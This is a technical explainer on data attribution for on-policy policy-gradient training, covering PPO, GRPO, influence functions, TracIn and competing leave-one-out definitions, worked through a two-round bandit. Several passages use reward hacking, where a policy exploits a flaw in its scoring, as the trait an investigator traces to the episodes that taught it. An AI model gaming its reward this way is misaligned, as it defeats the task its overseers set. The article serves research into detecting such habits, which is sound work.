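# Influence functions and data attribution for on-policy policy-gradient training

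## How policy-gradient training works and what an influence estimate is

Data attribution estimates how much a given piece of training data shaped a trained model. Most attribution methods come from supervised learning, where a model fits a dataset collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In on-policy reinforcement learning, which engineers use to train simulated robots, game players and language models, the model produces its own training data as it learns. An example that changes the model therefore also changes later examples, which violates assumptions behind the standard attribution methods.

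### The policy gradient

A *policy* is the rule that picks actions. In current systems it is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete run of the policy, such as a game, a robot trial, or a language model's response to a prompt. Each step of an episode yields a *reward*, which may be zero, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards, sometimes with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average over all episodes the policy might produce.

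*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to language models solving problems with checkable answers. The state is the prompt plus every token (word or word fragment) written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the response ends, when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The return alone is a crude measure of how much credit an action deserves. If every action available in a state leads to a return of about 100, an action that led to 101 deserves very little credit. The *advantage* corrects for this. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, defines it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and $V(s)$ is the expected return when the policy also chooses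 the action in $s$. A positive advantage means that the action's expected return is higher than the policy's average from that state.

To climb $J$ by gradient ascent one needs its derivative, which looks awkward, because $J$ is an average over episodes whose probabilities themselves depend on $\theta$. OpenAI's *Part 3* gets there in a few lines. The probability of an episode is a product of the starting state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the environment drops out of the derivative. The identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$ then turns the derivative of an average back into an average, which sampled episodes can estimate:

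$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The derivation first gives this formula with the episode's return in place of $A$. Replacing the return with the advantage reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. The update raises the log-probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers it for actions with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

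The expectation is over episodes sampled from the *current* policy. After one update, the episodes already collected come from the previous policy, so strictly speaking the formula no longer applies to them.

### PPO, GRPO and the cycle of rounds

Discarding every batch after a single gradient step wastes a lot of data, but taking many steps on the same batch is risky. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that it often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm, PPO, limits how much the policy can gain by moving away from the one that gathered the data. It maximizes the average, over a batch of records, of

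$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

A *record* here is one state and action from an episode, together with its reward and advantage. The ratio $\rho$ compares the action's probability under the changing policy with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the episode, so it starts at 1. $\hat A$ is an estimate of the advantage. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose an action has a positive advantage and its probability has risen by 25 percent. The clipped term is then the smaller one, and it is constant in $\theta$, so the record contributes no gradient. The same happens to an action with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent. A record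 can therefore contribute a gradient in one step of an update and none in the next, which complicates differentiating its influence.

The limit greatly affects performance. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. They also tried several versions of a smooth penalty instead of clipping, based on the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the old and new policies. These scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

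PPO computes $\hat A$ using a second neural network that estimates $V(s)$. The prediction error at one step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current state. The advantage estimate adds up these errors from step $t$ onward, giving later steps smaller weights. Because the value network is still being trained too, $\hat A$ can be very inaccurate and even have the wrong sign.

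For a language model the value network is usually another model of about the same size, which is expensive, and it has to judge half-finished responses when the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to do without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, these receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage:

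$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four responses is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Because the signal comes entirely from comparing responses within a group, GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

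The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped term, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group, minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. Some later versions, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. The original experiment used 64 responses per question and one update per sampled batch. At that update, $\rho$ equals 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect and the reward part of the gradient is the plain policy gradient. Clipping does have an effect in implementations that take several steps per batch.

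PPO and GRPO repeat the same cycle. The current policy generates a batch of episodes, the algorithm computes rewards and advantages, then updates the parameters with one or more gradient steps, and the new policy generates the next batch. One pass through this cycle is a *round*.

### Influence on a fixed dataset

Attribution starts from the question of how the trained model would differ if one example had been missing. We measure the difference with a *target function* $f(\theta)$, a measurable quantity such as the loss on a test example or the probability of a particular action. The *leave-one-out effect* of example $z$ is the change in $f$ when we remove $z$ and train again. Measuring it is simple but too slow to be practical. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) includes experiments on a small digit classifier with 55,000 training images,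 and measuring the leave-one-out effect of every image would take 55,000 retrainings.

They brought in a shortcut from robust statistics. Instead of deleting $z$, change its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount, work out how the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$ shift, and extrapolate to full removal. At the original optimum the gradient of the total loss is zero. After the small change in weight, the parameters must move until the gradient is zero again, and a linear approximation gives the size of the move. With $n$ training examples and loss $\ell$, the estimated effect of removing $z$ is

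$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\;\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, the example's gradient, gives the direction and strength of $z$'s pull on the parameters. If the model already fits an example perfectly, this gradient is near zero, and removing the example changes almost nothing. The leftmost factor, the target's gradient, describes how $f$ changes with the parameters. An example that pulls the parameters only in directions that leave $f$ unchanged has zero influence on $f$, however strong the pull.

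The inverse of $H$ comes between the two gradients. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures curvature. Removing $z$ barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, but a gradient of the same size moves them much further where the loss is flat. Koh and Liang show that without the inverse Hessian, the score can rate harmful examples as helpful. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, the simplified score rates every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognizing a given 7, although many of them make that recognition worse.

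As a simple example, suppose the model is the average of ten numbers, fitted by minimizing half the mean squared error, and the target is that average. Let the average be 5 and one of the numbers be 14. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the average by −9/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4. The prediction is off because the formula extrapolates from an infinitesimal change to a whole removal, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

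*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) restates the same expression to value individual rollouts in reinforcement learning for language models. It writes the Hessian as a sum over examples, which absorbs the $1/n$.

### What on-policy training breaks

The derivation assumes that removing an example leaves the other examples unchanged, that training minimizes one fixed objective, and that the parameters have reached its minimum. The loss must also be twice differentiable, with an invertible Hessian $H$. Koh and Liang assume strict convexity, which guarantees that $H$ has an inverse.

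Neural networks violate the convexity condition in supervised learning as well as in policy-gradient training, but the method tolerates fairly large violations of its assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps and added a damping term to make the Hessian invertible. They still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential examples. That test used fixed training data, however. The method can also be applied to a robot policy when the training data is fixed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies the classical formula to robots that imitate a fixed set of demonstrations. It can reasonably make the usual assumptions because the robot's own episodes are used only to measure performance.

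On-policy training is different because the model generates its own training data. If an episode is removed from round 3, the policy after that round changes a little, so the episodes in round 4 come from a different distribution, and so on through the rest of the run. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two effects of an episode. The episode changes the parameters from which all later updates start, and those parameters then generate different data. The classical formula leaves out the second effect. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the resulting errors may compound exponentially over rounds. It adds that the second effect is hard to compute because one cannot simply differentiate through the random sampling of actions. The meaning of "without this episode" also becomes ambiguous, because one can either keep the later episodes fixed or let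 the altered policy generate new ones.

The loss also changes from round to round, because each round has a new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and new advantages. In GRPO, the loss on one response also depends on the other responses in its group. If we remove the only correct response from the group of four above and recompute the advantages, the three wrong answers are tied, and their advantages all go from −0.6 to zero. The classical derivation instead treats the loss as a sum of separate terms, where removing one leaves the others unchanged.

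Policy-gradient training doesn't meet the near-optimum assumption, because it doesn't approach the minimum of its batch loss, and the policy would be worse if it did. OpenAI stresses that this "loss" has the right gradient only at the parameters that generated the data. After the first step it no longer tracks performance, and optimization can drive it to minus infinity while the policy performs badly. The plain policy-gradient loss has no minimum, because making a bad action ever less likely lowers it without limit. PPO stops after a few small steps. The gradient that the derivation set to zero is therefore not zero, and $H$ need not be positive definite at the final parameters.

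Clipping also makes influence harder to estimate, because PPO's objective has kinks where the clip takes effect. Kinks cause problems even when the data is fixed. For a classifier with a kinked loss, Koh and Liang found that the influence formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When they computed influence on a smoothed version of the loss, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining. Liu and colleagues avoid the kinks by building their data-selection method on the KL-penalized form of PPO.

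Researchers have responded by narrowing the question until the assumptions roughly hold, or by extending the derivation to follow an episode's effect through later rounds. TracIn, which sums gradient products over training steps, is an example of the first approach.

### What the answer is for

The oldest use of influence estimates is debugging. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from a hospital dataset, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. They then trained a model on the remaining data to predict readmission, and it misjudged many children. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, but for one misjudged child, the influence scores of those four patients were 30 to 40 times as large as any other patient's. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding fault is often a bad advantage estimate. Hu and colleagues examined the records with the most harmful scores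 in FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task, and compared their advantages with better estimates from many fresh rollouts. A significant share had the wrong sign, so training rewarded poor moves and punished good ones.

Influence estimates can also help save training time by showing which prompts are worth generating responses to. Zhu and colleagues found that, for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating one batch of responses took about 320 seconds, while computing the gradient took about 36.

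Safety researchers could also use influence estimates to trace an unwanted trait to the episodes that taught it. The obvious example is reward hacking, where a policy collects reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A response that exploits the flaw gets a positive advantage, just as a correct one does, and the update makes every token in it more likely. An investigator would want to know which episodes started the habit and which entrenched it. Hu and colleagues did a similar analysis of a harmless behavior, a simulated car learning to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the records that most strengthened the behavior paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the target one. The study's scores cover one round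 at a time, so they identify what reinforced the behavior in that round but don't measure an early episode's effect through the later episodes it made possible.

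## What it can mean to remove one episode

Suppose an investigator suspects that one early episode taught a policy to exploit a flaw in its scoring, and wants to know how the policy would have turned out without that episode. The investigator could delete the episode and retrain from that point, but would have to choose how to supply data for the later rounds. There are several defensible ways to do this, and they give different results even in a run with two rounds and two possible actions.

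*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates three choices behind any question about removing an episode: which item to perturb, what happens to the later data, and what to measure at the end. When these choices differ between papers, their accuracy results can seem to conflict because the papers are estimating different quantities.

### A run with two rounds

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, in a two-armed bandit. It picks A with probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. If A stands for exploiting the flaw, $p$ is the strength of the trait. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. Each round is a one-action episode followed by one policy-gradient step with learning rate 1, using the reward in place of the advantage. If the policy picks A, $\theta$ rises by the derivative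 of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$, which is $1-p$. If it picks B, the reward is zero and $\theta$ does not change.

The policy draws A in round 1, so $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and $p$ to 0.622. If it draws A again in round 2, $\theta$ rises by 0.378 to 0.878, and $p$ rises to 0.706. If it draws B in round 2, $p$ stays at 0.622. Without the first episode, $p$ would be 0.5 at the start of round 2, and drawing A would raise it to 0.622.

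| Final $p$ | Round 2 draws A | Round 2 draws B |
|---|---|---|
| With round 1's episode | 0.706 | 0.622 |
| Without it | 0.622 | 0.500 |

The target function is the final $p$. Removing the episode lowers it, or lowers it on average, so the leave-one-out effects are negative. The numbers below give the size of the drop. We still have to choose which entry in the top row to compare with which entry in the bottom row.

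### Where the later episodes come from

Let $D_t$ be the batch of episodes in round $t$, and let $\xi_t$ be the random numbers used to generate it. The parameters $\theta_t$ and $\xi_t$ determine the batch, $D_t = G(\theta_t, \xi_t)$, and the update then gives $\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$. Removing episode $z$ from round $k$ changes the updated parameters to $\theta'_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, D_k \setminus z)$.

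**Removal within one round** stops after that round's update and measures $f(\theta'_{k+1}) - f(\theta_{k+1})$. In the bandit, the drop is 0.622 − 0.500 = 0.122. Hu and colleagues restrict their framework to a single round. The round's batch already exists when the update begins, so there is no need to decide what later episodes would have looked like. However, later training may enlarge or erase the difference.

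**Fixed-rollout replay** continues to the end of the run but reuses the recorded batches, so $\theta'_{t+1} = U(\theta'_t, D_t)$ for every later round. If round 2 drew A in the original run, the replay reuses that A, and the drop is 0.706 − 0.622 = 0.084. This is smaller than 0.122 because the policy has not learned from the first A, so the second adds 0.5 to $\theta$ instead of 0.378. If round 2 drew B, no later update offsets the loss, and the drop stays at 0.122. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses this definition under the name replay-LOO (leave-one-out). Fixed-rollout replay isolates the optimization effect, which is the episode's influence through the parameters alone.

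With PPO or GRPO, replay also requires choosing which probability to use as the denominator of the ratio $\rho$. A has a probability of 0.5 in the replay, but its recorded probability is 0.622. Keeping the recorded value multiplies the second update by 0.80, and the drop becomes 0.107 instead of 0.084.

**Resampled retraining with shared random numbers** lets the changed policy generate its own later episodes, using the original run's random draws: $\theta'_{t+1} = U(\theta'_t, G(\theta'_t, \xi_t))$. Suppose the computer picks a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and chooses A when $u < p$. In round 2, the original policy chooses A when $u < 0.622$, and the changed policy chooses A when $u < 0.5$.

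- If $u$ is below 0.5, both choose A, and the drop is 0.706 − 0.622 = 0.084.
- If $u$ is between 0.5 and 0.622, the original policy chooses A and the changed one chooses B. The drop is 0.706 − 0.500 = 0.206.
- If $u$ is above 0.622, both choose B, and the drop is 0.622 − 0.500 = 0.122.

In the middle case, removing the first episode also prevents the second one, which replay rules out by construction.

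With only two actions, there are few ways to turn a random number into a choice. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the result of a single run can depend on how the software converts random numbers into tokens. Once two responses differ in one token, the shared random numbers apply to different contexts, and sharing them no longer keeps the runs close.

**The average over random numbers** removes that dependence. It weights each case by its probability:

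$$0.500 \times 0.084 \;+\; 0.122 \times 0.206 \;+\; 0.378 \times 0.122 \;=\; 0.113$$

Averaging each row of the table separately and then subtracting gives the same number, so the two sets of runs need not share random numbers. Sharing them only reduces the noise in an experiment. This average is Rege's preferred target. It holds the history fixed up to and including the round with the episode, then averages over everything afterwards. Fixing the later history as well would turn it back into replay. If less of the history were fixed, the average would include runs in which round 1 drew B, so it would no longer be specific to the episode under study.

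### How replay and resampling differ

Averaging the replay results over the original policy's draws gives 0.622 × 0.084 + 0.378 × 0.122 = 0.098. The remaining 0.015 is the sampling effect: the first episode makes a second A more likely by 0.122, and a second A is worth 0.122 to the policy that lacks the first. Rege proves the general version for small changes in an episode's weight $w$. With $c$ standing for a possible sequence of later data and $P_w(c)$ for its probability,

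$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[f] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\Big|\,\text{later data fixed}\right] \;+\; \sum_c \frac{dP_w(c)}{dw}\, f(\theta_c)$$

where $\theta_c$ denotes the final parameters after sequence $c$. The sum is zero if the episode has no influence on which data comes later, as in ordinary supervised learning. It is also zero if every possible sequence leads to the same final value.

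The two terms can have opposite signs, and the replay term can be the smaller of the two. Rege's example uses a different bandit, where the first episode draws action A, earns a reward and raises $p$, the probability of A, from 1/4 to 1/2. Action B earns a reward almost as often as A, and round 2 has a high learning rate. Each update divides by the probability of the chosen action, so a higher $p$ weakens the next push toward A and strengthens the next push toward B. With round 2's draws fixed, extra weight on the first episode lowers the final $p$ on average. If the policy draws again, the extra weight makes A more likely in round 2, and the large update reinforces whichever action is drawn, so the final $p$ rises on average. Rege shows that the gap between the two averages shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and the policy stays away from probabilities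 of 0 and 1.

If the parameters affect later data only through known action probabilities, an investigator can compute the resampled average without generating new episodes, by reweighting continuations collected under the original policy. In the bandit, continuations that drew A get weight 0.5/0.622 = 0.80, and those that drew B get weight 0.5/0.378 = 1.32. This method needs many continuations from the same point, but an ordinary training run supplies only one. If the parameters also affect prompts or rewards in some unknown way, Rege proves that even complete knowledge of the original policy's possible runs is not enough to determine the resampled average.

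### Less weight, or a different episode

As in the classical formula, an investigator can change an episode's weight $w$ slightly instead of deleting the episode. A weight of 1 means normal training, and a weight of 0 means no update from the episode. In the bandit, $\theta$ after round 1 is $0.5w$. Extrapolating the slope of the average to full removal predicts a drop of 0.104, while the true average drop is 0.113. For replay with a second A, the predicted drop is 0.079 and the true drop is 0.084.

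The slope can be badly misleading for a single resampled run. When $u = 0.56$, for example, full removal lowers $p$ by 0.206. As $w$ falls from 1, round 2 keeps drawing A until $w$ reaches about 0.48, where the draw switches to B and the final $p$ jumps from 0.664 to 0.560. The slope at $w = 1$ does not reflect that jump, so it gives 0.079, the same as replay. A derivative captures the sampling effect only after averaging over the random numbers, because the probability of A changes smoothly even though each individual draw does not. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a method for computing such slopes exactly on fixed datasets, similarly requires the trained model to respond smoothly to the weights, because otherwise no simple formula can predict the effect of removing data.

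Giving an episode zero weight and deleting it can also affect the rest of the batch differently. Liu and colleagues reduce a record's weight but still divide the summed gradients by the original batch size. Deleting one of four episodes and dividing by three instead makes each remaining episode count a third more. In GRPO, deleting a group's only correct response can reset the other responses' advantages to zero, as described earlier, while giving it zero weight leaves them negative.

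A third possibility is to replace the episode with a fresh one from the same policy, which compares it with what the policy would typically have produced. In the bandit, if the original episode drew A, the replacement also draws A half the time, which changes nothing, and draws B half the time, which here has the same effect as removal. The final $p$ therefore drops by half of 0.113, or 0.057, on average. The choice between deletion and replacement matters more for an episode that drew B. Deleting it has no effect because it caused no update, but replacing it raises the final $p$ by 0.057 on average because the new episode might draw A.

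### What counts as one item

An episode is only one of the units an investigator could remove. PPO usually goes over a batch several times, so it uses each record more than once. In the HalfCheetah experiments of Liu and colleagues, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, each round collects 4,096 records and passes over them 20 times. The smallest unit is a single one of a record's 20 uses. Hu and colleagues instead add up a record's contributions over all its uses within the round. Removing a whole episode means removing every use of every record in it. In the language-model experiment of Liu and colleagues, with responses of 30 tokens and four passes per batch, removing one response means removing 120 uses. An investigator could also remove a whole batch. Rege argues that, whatever the unit, the same content in different rounds counts as different items because it reaches the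 policy at different stages of learning.

The effects of removing small units don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing a larger unit that contains them. If both rounds of the bandit drew A, removing either episode under fixed-rollout replay lowers the final $p$ by 0.084. Removing both lowers it by 0.206, from 0.706 to 0.500. This is more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.168, because when only one episode is removed, the other partly makes up for it.

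GRPO produces similar interactions within a single batch. If two of four responses to a prompt are correct, deleting either one and recomputing the advantages still leaves a correct response to reinforce, but deleting both leaves no learning signal from that prompt. The two responses are substitutes, which deleting them one at a time would not show.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a common test of attribution methods. It adds up the scores of the items in each of many subsets, then computes the rank correlation between those totals and the measured effects of removing the subsets. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the test assumes that influence is roughly additive. A method could therefore estimate every individual effect correctly and still fall short of a perfect LDS.

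### One run or the average run

The bandit's 0.206 and 0.113 are both correct. The first applies to a particular run in which round 2 happened to draw $u = 0.56$, and the second to what the training procedure tends to produce after round 1 has drawn A.

The distinction already exists in supervised learning, where initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, while users often want to know about a specific model they already have. They split the expected squared error of a prediction into the error in predicting the average and the variation of individual runs around it. No method can reduce the second part without knowing the random draws. In the bandit, using the correct average effect of 0.113 to predict the effect in a single run with shared random numbers typically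 gives an error of about 0.04. Fixing every source of randomness removes this part of the error and makes the question about a specific model. In on-policy training, those sources also include the policy's action draws and any randomness in the environment. Averaging accurate single-run answers over many random seeds gives the average effect for the training procedure.

Removing an example can also change the trained model in important ways that the average over runs doesn't show. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a sample from a distribution of possible models and studies how removing an example changes that distribution. It considers the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small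 curve-fitting task, removing the example that most affected the distribution shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Removing a different example changed the mean most. With handwritten digits, some examples strongly affected the variance but had very little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

Their experiments use fixed datasets, but the idea applies directly to on-policy training. When the bandit's training includes the first episode, the final $p$ is either 0.706 or 0.622, with a standard deviation of 0.041. Without that episode, $p$ is either 0.622 or 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.061. The episode strengthens the trait and also makes its final strength more predictable.

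### What RL-LOO leaves open

Liu and colleagues give the most explicit definition of removal across rounds in an on-policy experiment. Their unit is one use of a record $z^*$, in minibatch $l$ of round $k$. They remove that use and repeat the rest of training, "including the induced changes in future sampling", to obtain final parameters $\tilde\theta_T^{(M;-z^*)}$, where $T$ is the last round and $M$ the last update in it. They then define

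$$\text{RL-LOO}^{(k,l)}(z^*; f) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{(M;-z^*)}\big) - f\big(\theta_T^{(M)}\big)$$

The definition includes resampling, which rules out fixed-rollout replay. It doesn't specify whether the two runs share random numbers or whether to average over those numbers. For the bandit, RL-LOO could be −0.084, −0.206 or −0.122 in a single pair of runs with shared random numbers, or −0.113 on average.

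The notation has one set of final parameters on each side, which suggests a single pair of runs. The rest of the paper mostly uses averages. Its proof that the RL-IF estimator approximates RL-LOO uses the expected update and ignores minibatch noise. Its LDS test averages 32 resampled retrainings for each removed subset, and a direct test on FrozenLake uses 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deletion. Another comparison, described as ground-truth leave-one-out retraining, keeps the later episodes fixed, so it measures replay.

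A hybrid reading is also easy to adopt by accident, by averaging many retrainings without the item and then subtracting the result of the one original run. In the bandit, the retrainings average 0.561. If the original run drew A in round 2, it ended at 0.706 and the apparent drop is 0.145. If it drew B, the apparent drop is 0.061. Neither is the average effect, because the comparison mixes the first episode's influence with the chance outcome of the second draw. The error is the same for every item removed from the same round, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it distorts the size of each effect and can reverse the sign of a small one.

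### Choosing a definition to trace a trait

For someone tracing a trait, the definitions correspond to different questions:

| Question about the trait | Definition | Drop in the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Did this episode strengthen it at the time? | Removal within one round | 0.122 |
| How much of its final strength depends on this episode, given the later episodes that occurred? | Fixed-rollout replay | 0.084 or 0.122 |
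| How strong would it be in this model if the same run had gone on without the episode? | Resampling with shared random numbers | 0.084, 0.206 or 0.122 |
| How much does an episode like this, at this point, tend to strengthen it? | Resampling, averaged over random numbers | 0.113 |
| How sensitive is it to the weight on this episode? | Slight down-weighting, averaged | 0.104 |
| Did it matter that the policy produced this episode instead of a typical one? | Replacement, averaged | 0.057 |

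The choice between fixed-rollout replay and resampling matters most for an episode that started a habit. Suppose a policy discovers an exploit in round 3 and uses it in hundreds of later episodes. Fixed-rollout replay removes the discovery but still trains on those later episodes, so the policy learns the habit anyway and the discovery looks unimportant. With resampling, the later exploits can disappear too. If the flaw is easy to find, however, the retrained policy will soon rediscover it, and the effect will be small because another episode would have taught the habit. Replay makes the discovery look unimportant whether or not the flaw is easy to find, so it cannot show whether the policy would have learned the exploit without that episode.

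If an engineer plans to train a new model from scratch, the new run will never produce exactly the same episode. Even the averaged effect assumes the original history up to that episode's round, which the new run won't share. For that engineer, the effect of an episode is mainly evidence about things that will recur, such as a flawed reward or a prompt that tends to elicit the exploit.

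## The case for measuring influence within one update round

Replay and resampling give different results only after the round in which the policy learned from the episode. Hu and colleagues therefore study one round at a time. Within a round, the batch stays fixed while the parameters move from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$, so the update resembles supervised training on a small dataset, and leaving out one record has a clear meaning.

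Measuring influence within one round also suits many practical questions. A bad advantage estimate does its direct damage in the update that uses it, and an engineer who finds it before the update can still discard it. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues ask which experience is most helpful or harmful at the agent's current stage of training, which one round's data is enough to address. The calculation also adds little time. In their language-model experiment, scoring a round's 256 responses took about 2 seconds, while a standard update on them took about 86.

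### TracIn

The framework adapts TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues developed for supervised learning in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). TracIn doesn't require the model to be near an optimum and doesn't use a Hessian, so it avoids two of the assumptions that policy-gradient training breaks.

Suppose step $j$ of an update uses a minibatch $B_j$ of $b$ records. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of record $i$'s term in the objective that training maximizes, and let $\eta_j$ be the learning rate. Plain gradient ascent moves the parameters by

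$$\theta_{j+1} - \theta_j = \frac{\eta_j}{b}\sum_{i \in B_j} g_i(\theta_j)$$

If the step is small, the target function $f$ changes by roughly its own gradient times this move:

$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \;\approx\; \frac{\eta_j}{b}\sum_{i \in B_j} \nabla f(\theta_j)^{\top} g_i(\theta_j)$$

The right-hand side has one term per record, and that term is the record's credit for the step. Its TracIn score is the total credit over all the steps that used it:

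$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i) = \sum_{j:\, i \in B_j} \frac{\eta_j}{b}\, \nabla f(\theta_j)^{\top} g_i(\theta_j)$$

A positive score means the record pushed the target up. The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign, because removing such a record lowers the target.

The method handles PPO's clipping without special treatment. When clipping cancels a record's gradient at some step, $g_i$ is zero there and the record gets no credit for that step. For filtering, Hu and colleagues use a version that takes less compute because it evaluates both gradients only at the start of the round. Every ratio $\rho$ is 1 at that point, so this version misses the effect of clipping.

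Pruthi and colleagues start from an idealized case in which each step uses a single example. The example's credit is then the actual change in the target during that step, and the credits add up exactly to the change over all of training. When a step uses a minibatch, the actual change has no obvious division among the examples, but the first-order approximation is a sum with one term per example, so it divides naturally. The approximation can be very accurate for a single step. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step.

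### A ledger of the whole run

In supervised learning, a model usually trains on the same example in every pass through the dataset, so the example's TracIn score includes terms from the whole of training. An on-policy algorithm normally discards an episode after one round, so even if TracIn covers the complete run, the score for an episode from round 3 includes only terms from the steps in round 3.

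To first order, the scores of all the episodes still add up to the total change in the target over the run. In the two-round bandit, for example, the target is $p$, the probability of action A, whose derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. If both rounds draw A, the first episode moves $\theta$ by 0.5 when the derivative is 0.25, so its score is 0.125. The second moves $\theta$ by 0.378 when the derivative is 0.235, so its score is 0.089.

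| | Round 1's episode | Round 2's episode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn score | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.214 |
| Actual rise in $p$ during its round | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.206 |
| Drop in final $p$ if it alone is removed, with fixed-rollout replay | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.168 |

The scores are close to the actual changes, with a small error because the steps are not infinitesimal. They show how $p$ changed and which episode was responsible for each change. Unlike the scores, the leave-one-out effects in the bottom row don't come close to adding up to the total.

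The first episode's score would also be 0.125 if round 2 had drawn B. The score depends only on quantities known by the end of round 1, so it can't track a leave-one-out effect that depends on what happens later. If an episode in round 3 discovers an exploit and hundreds of later episodes repeat it, the ledger credits each episode for its own direct effect on the parameters but doesn't credit the discovery for making the repetitions possible.

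*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes this as a different view of influence. Most methods estimate how the model would change if the training set changed, while TracIn holds the training set fixed and divides up the change over time. Pruthi and colleagues think their approach is better when a dataset contains near copies. Deleting one copy may have no effect because the model can learn the same thing from the others, so leave-one-out can rate every copy as unimportant even when the copies together matter a lot. On-policy batches often contain near copies, especially once a policy starts repeating similar behavior.

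The ledger can differ from leave-one-out within a single round. Suppose PPO makes two passes over the bandit's first episode, with a clipping limit of 0.2. The first pass raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.622, which brings the ratio $\rho$ to 1.24. This is above 1.2, so the second pass is clipped and has no effect. TracIn gives the first use a score of 0.125 and the second a score of zero. But if we remove only the first use, the second is no longer clipped and raises $p$ to 0.622 by itself. Removing either use alone therefore leaves the final $p$ unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 0.122, close to the summed score. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by summing over all the uses of a record, but different records can compensate for each other's removal in the same way. Their standard setup makes 320 gradient steps per round, so there are many chances for this to happen.

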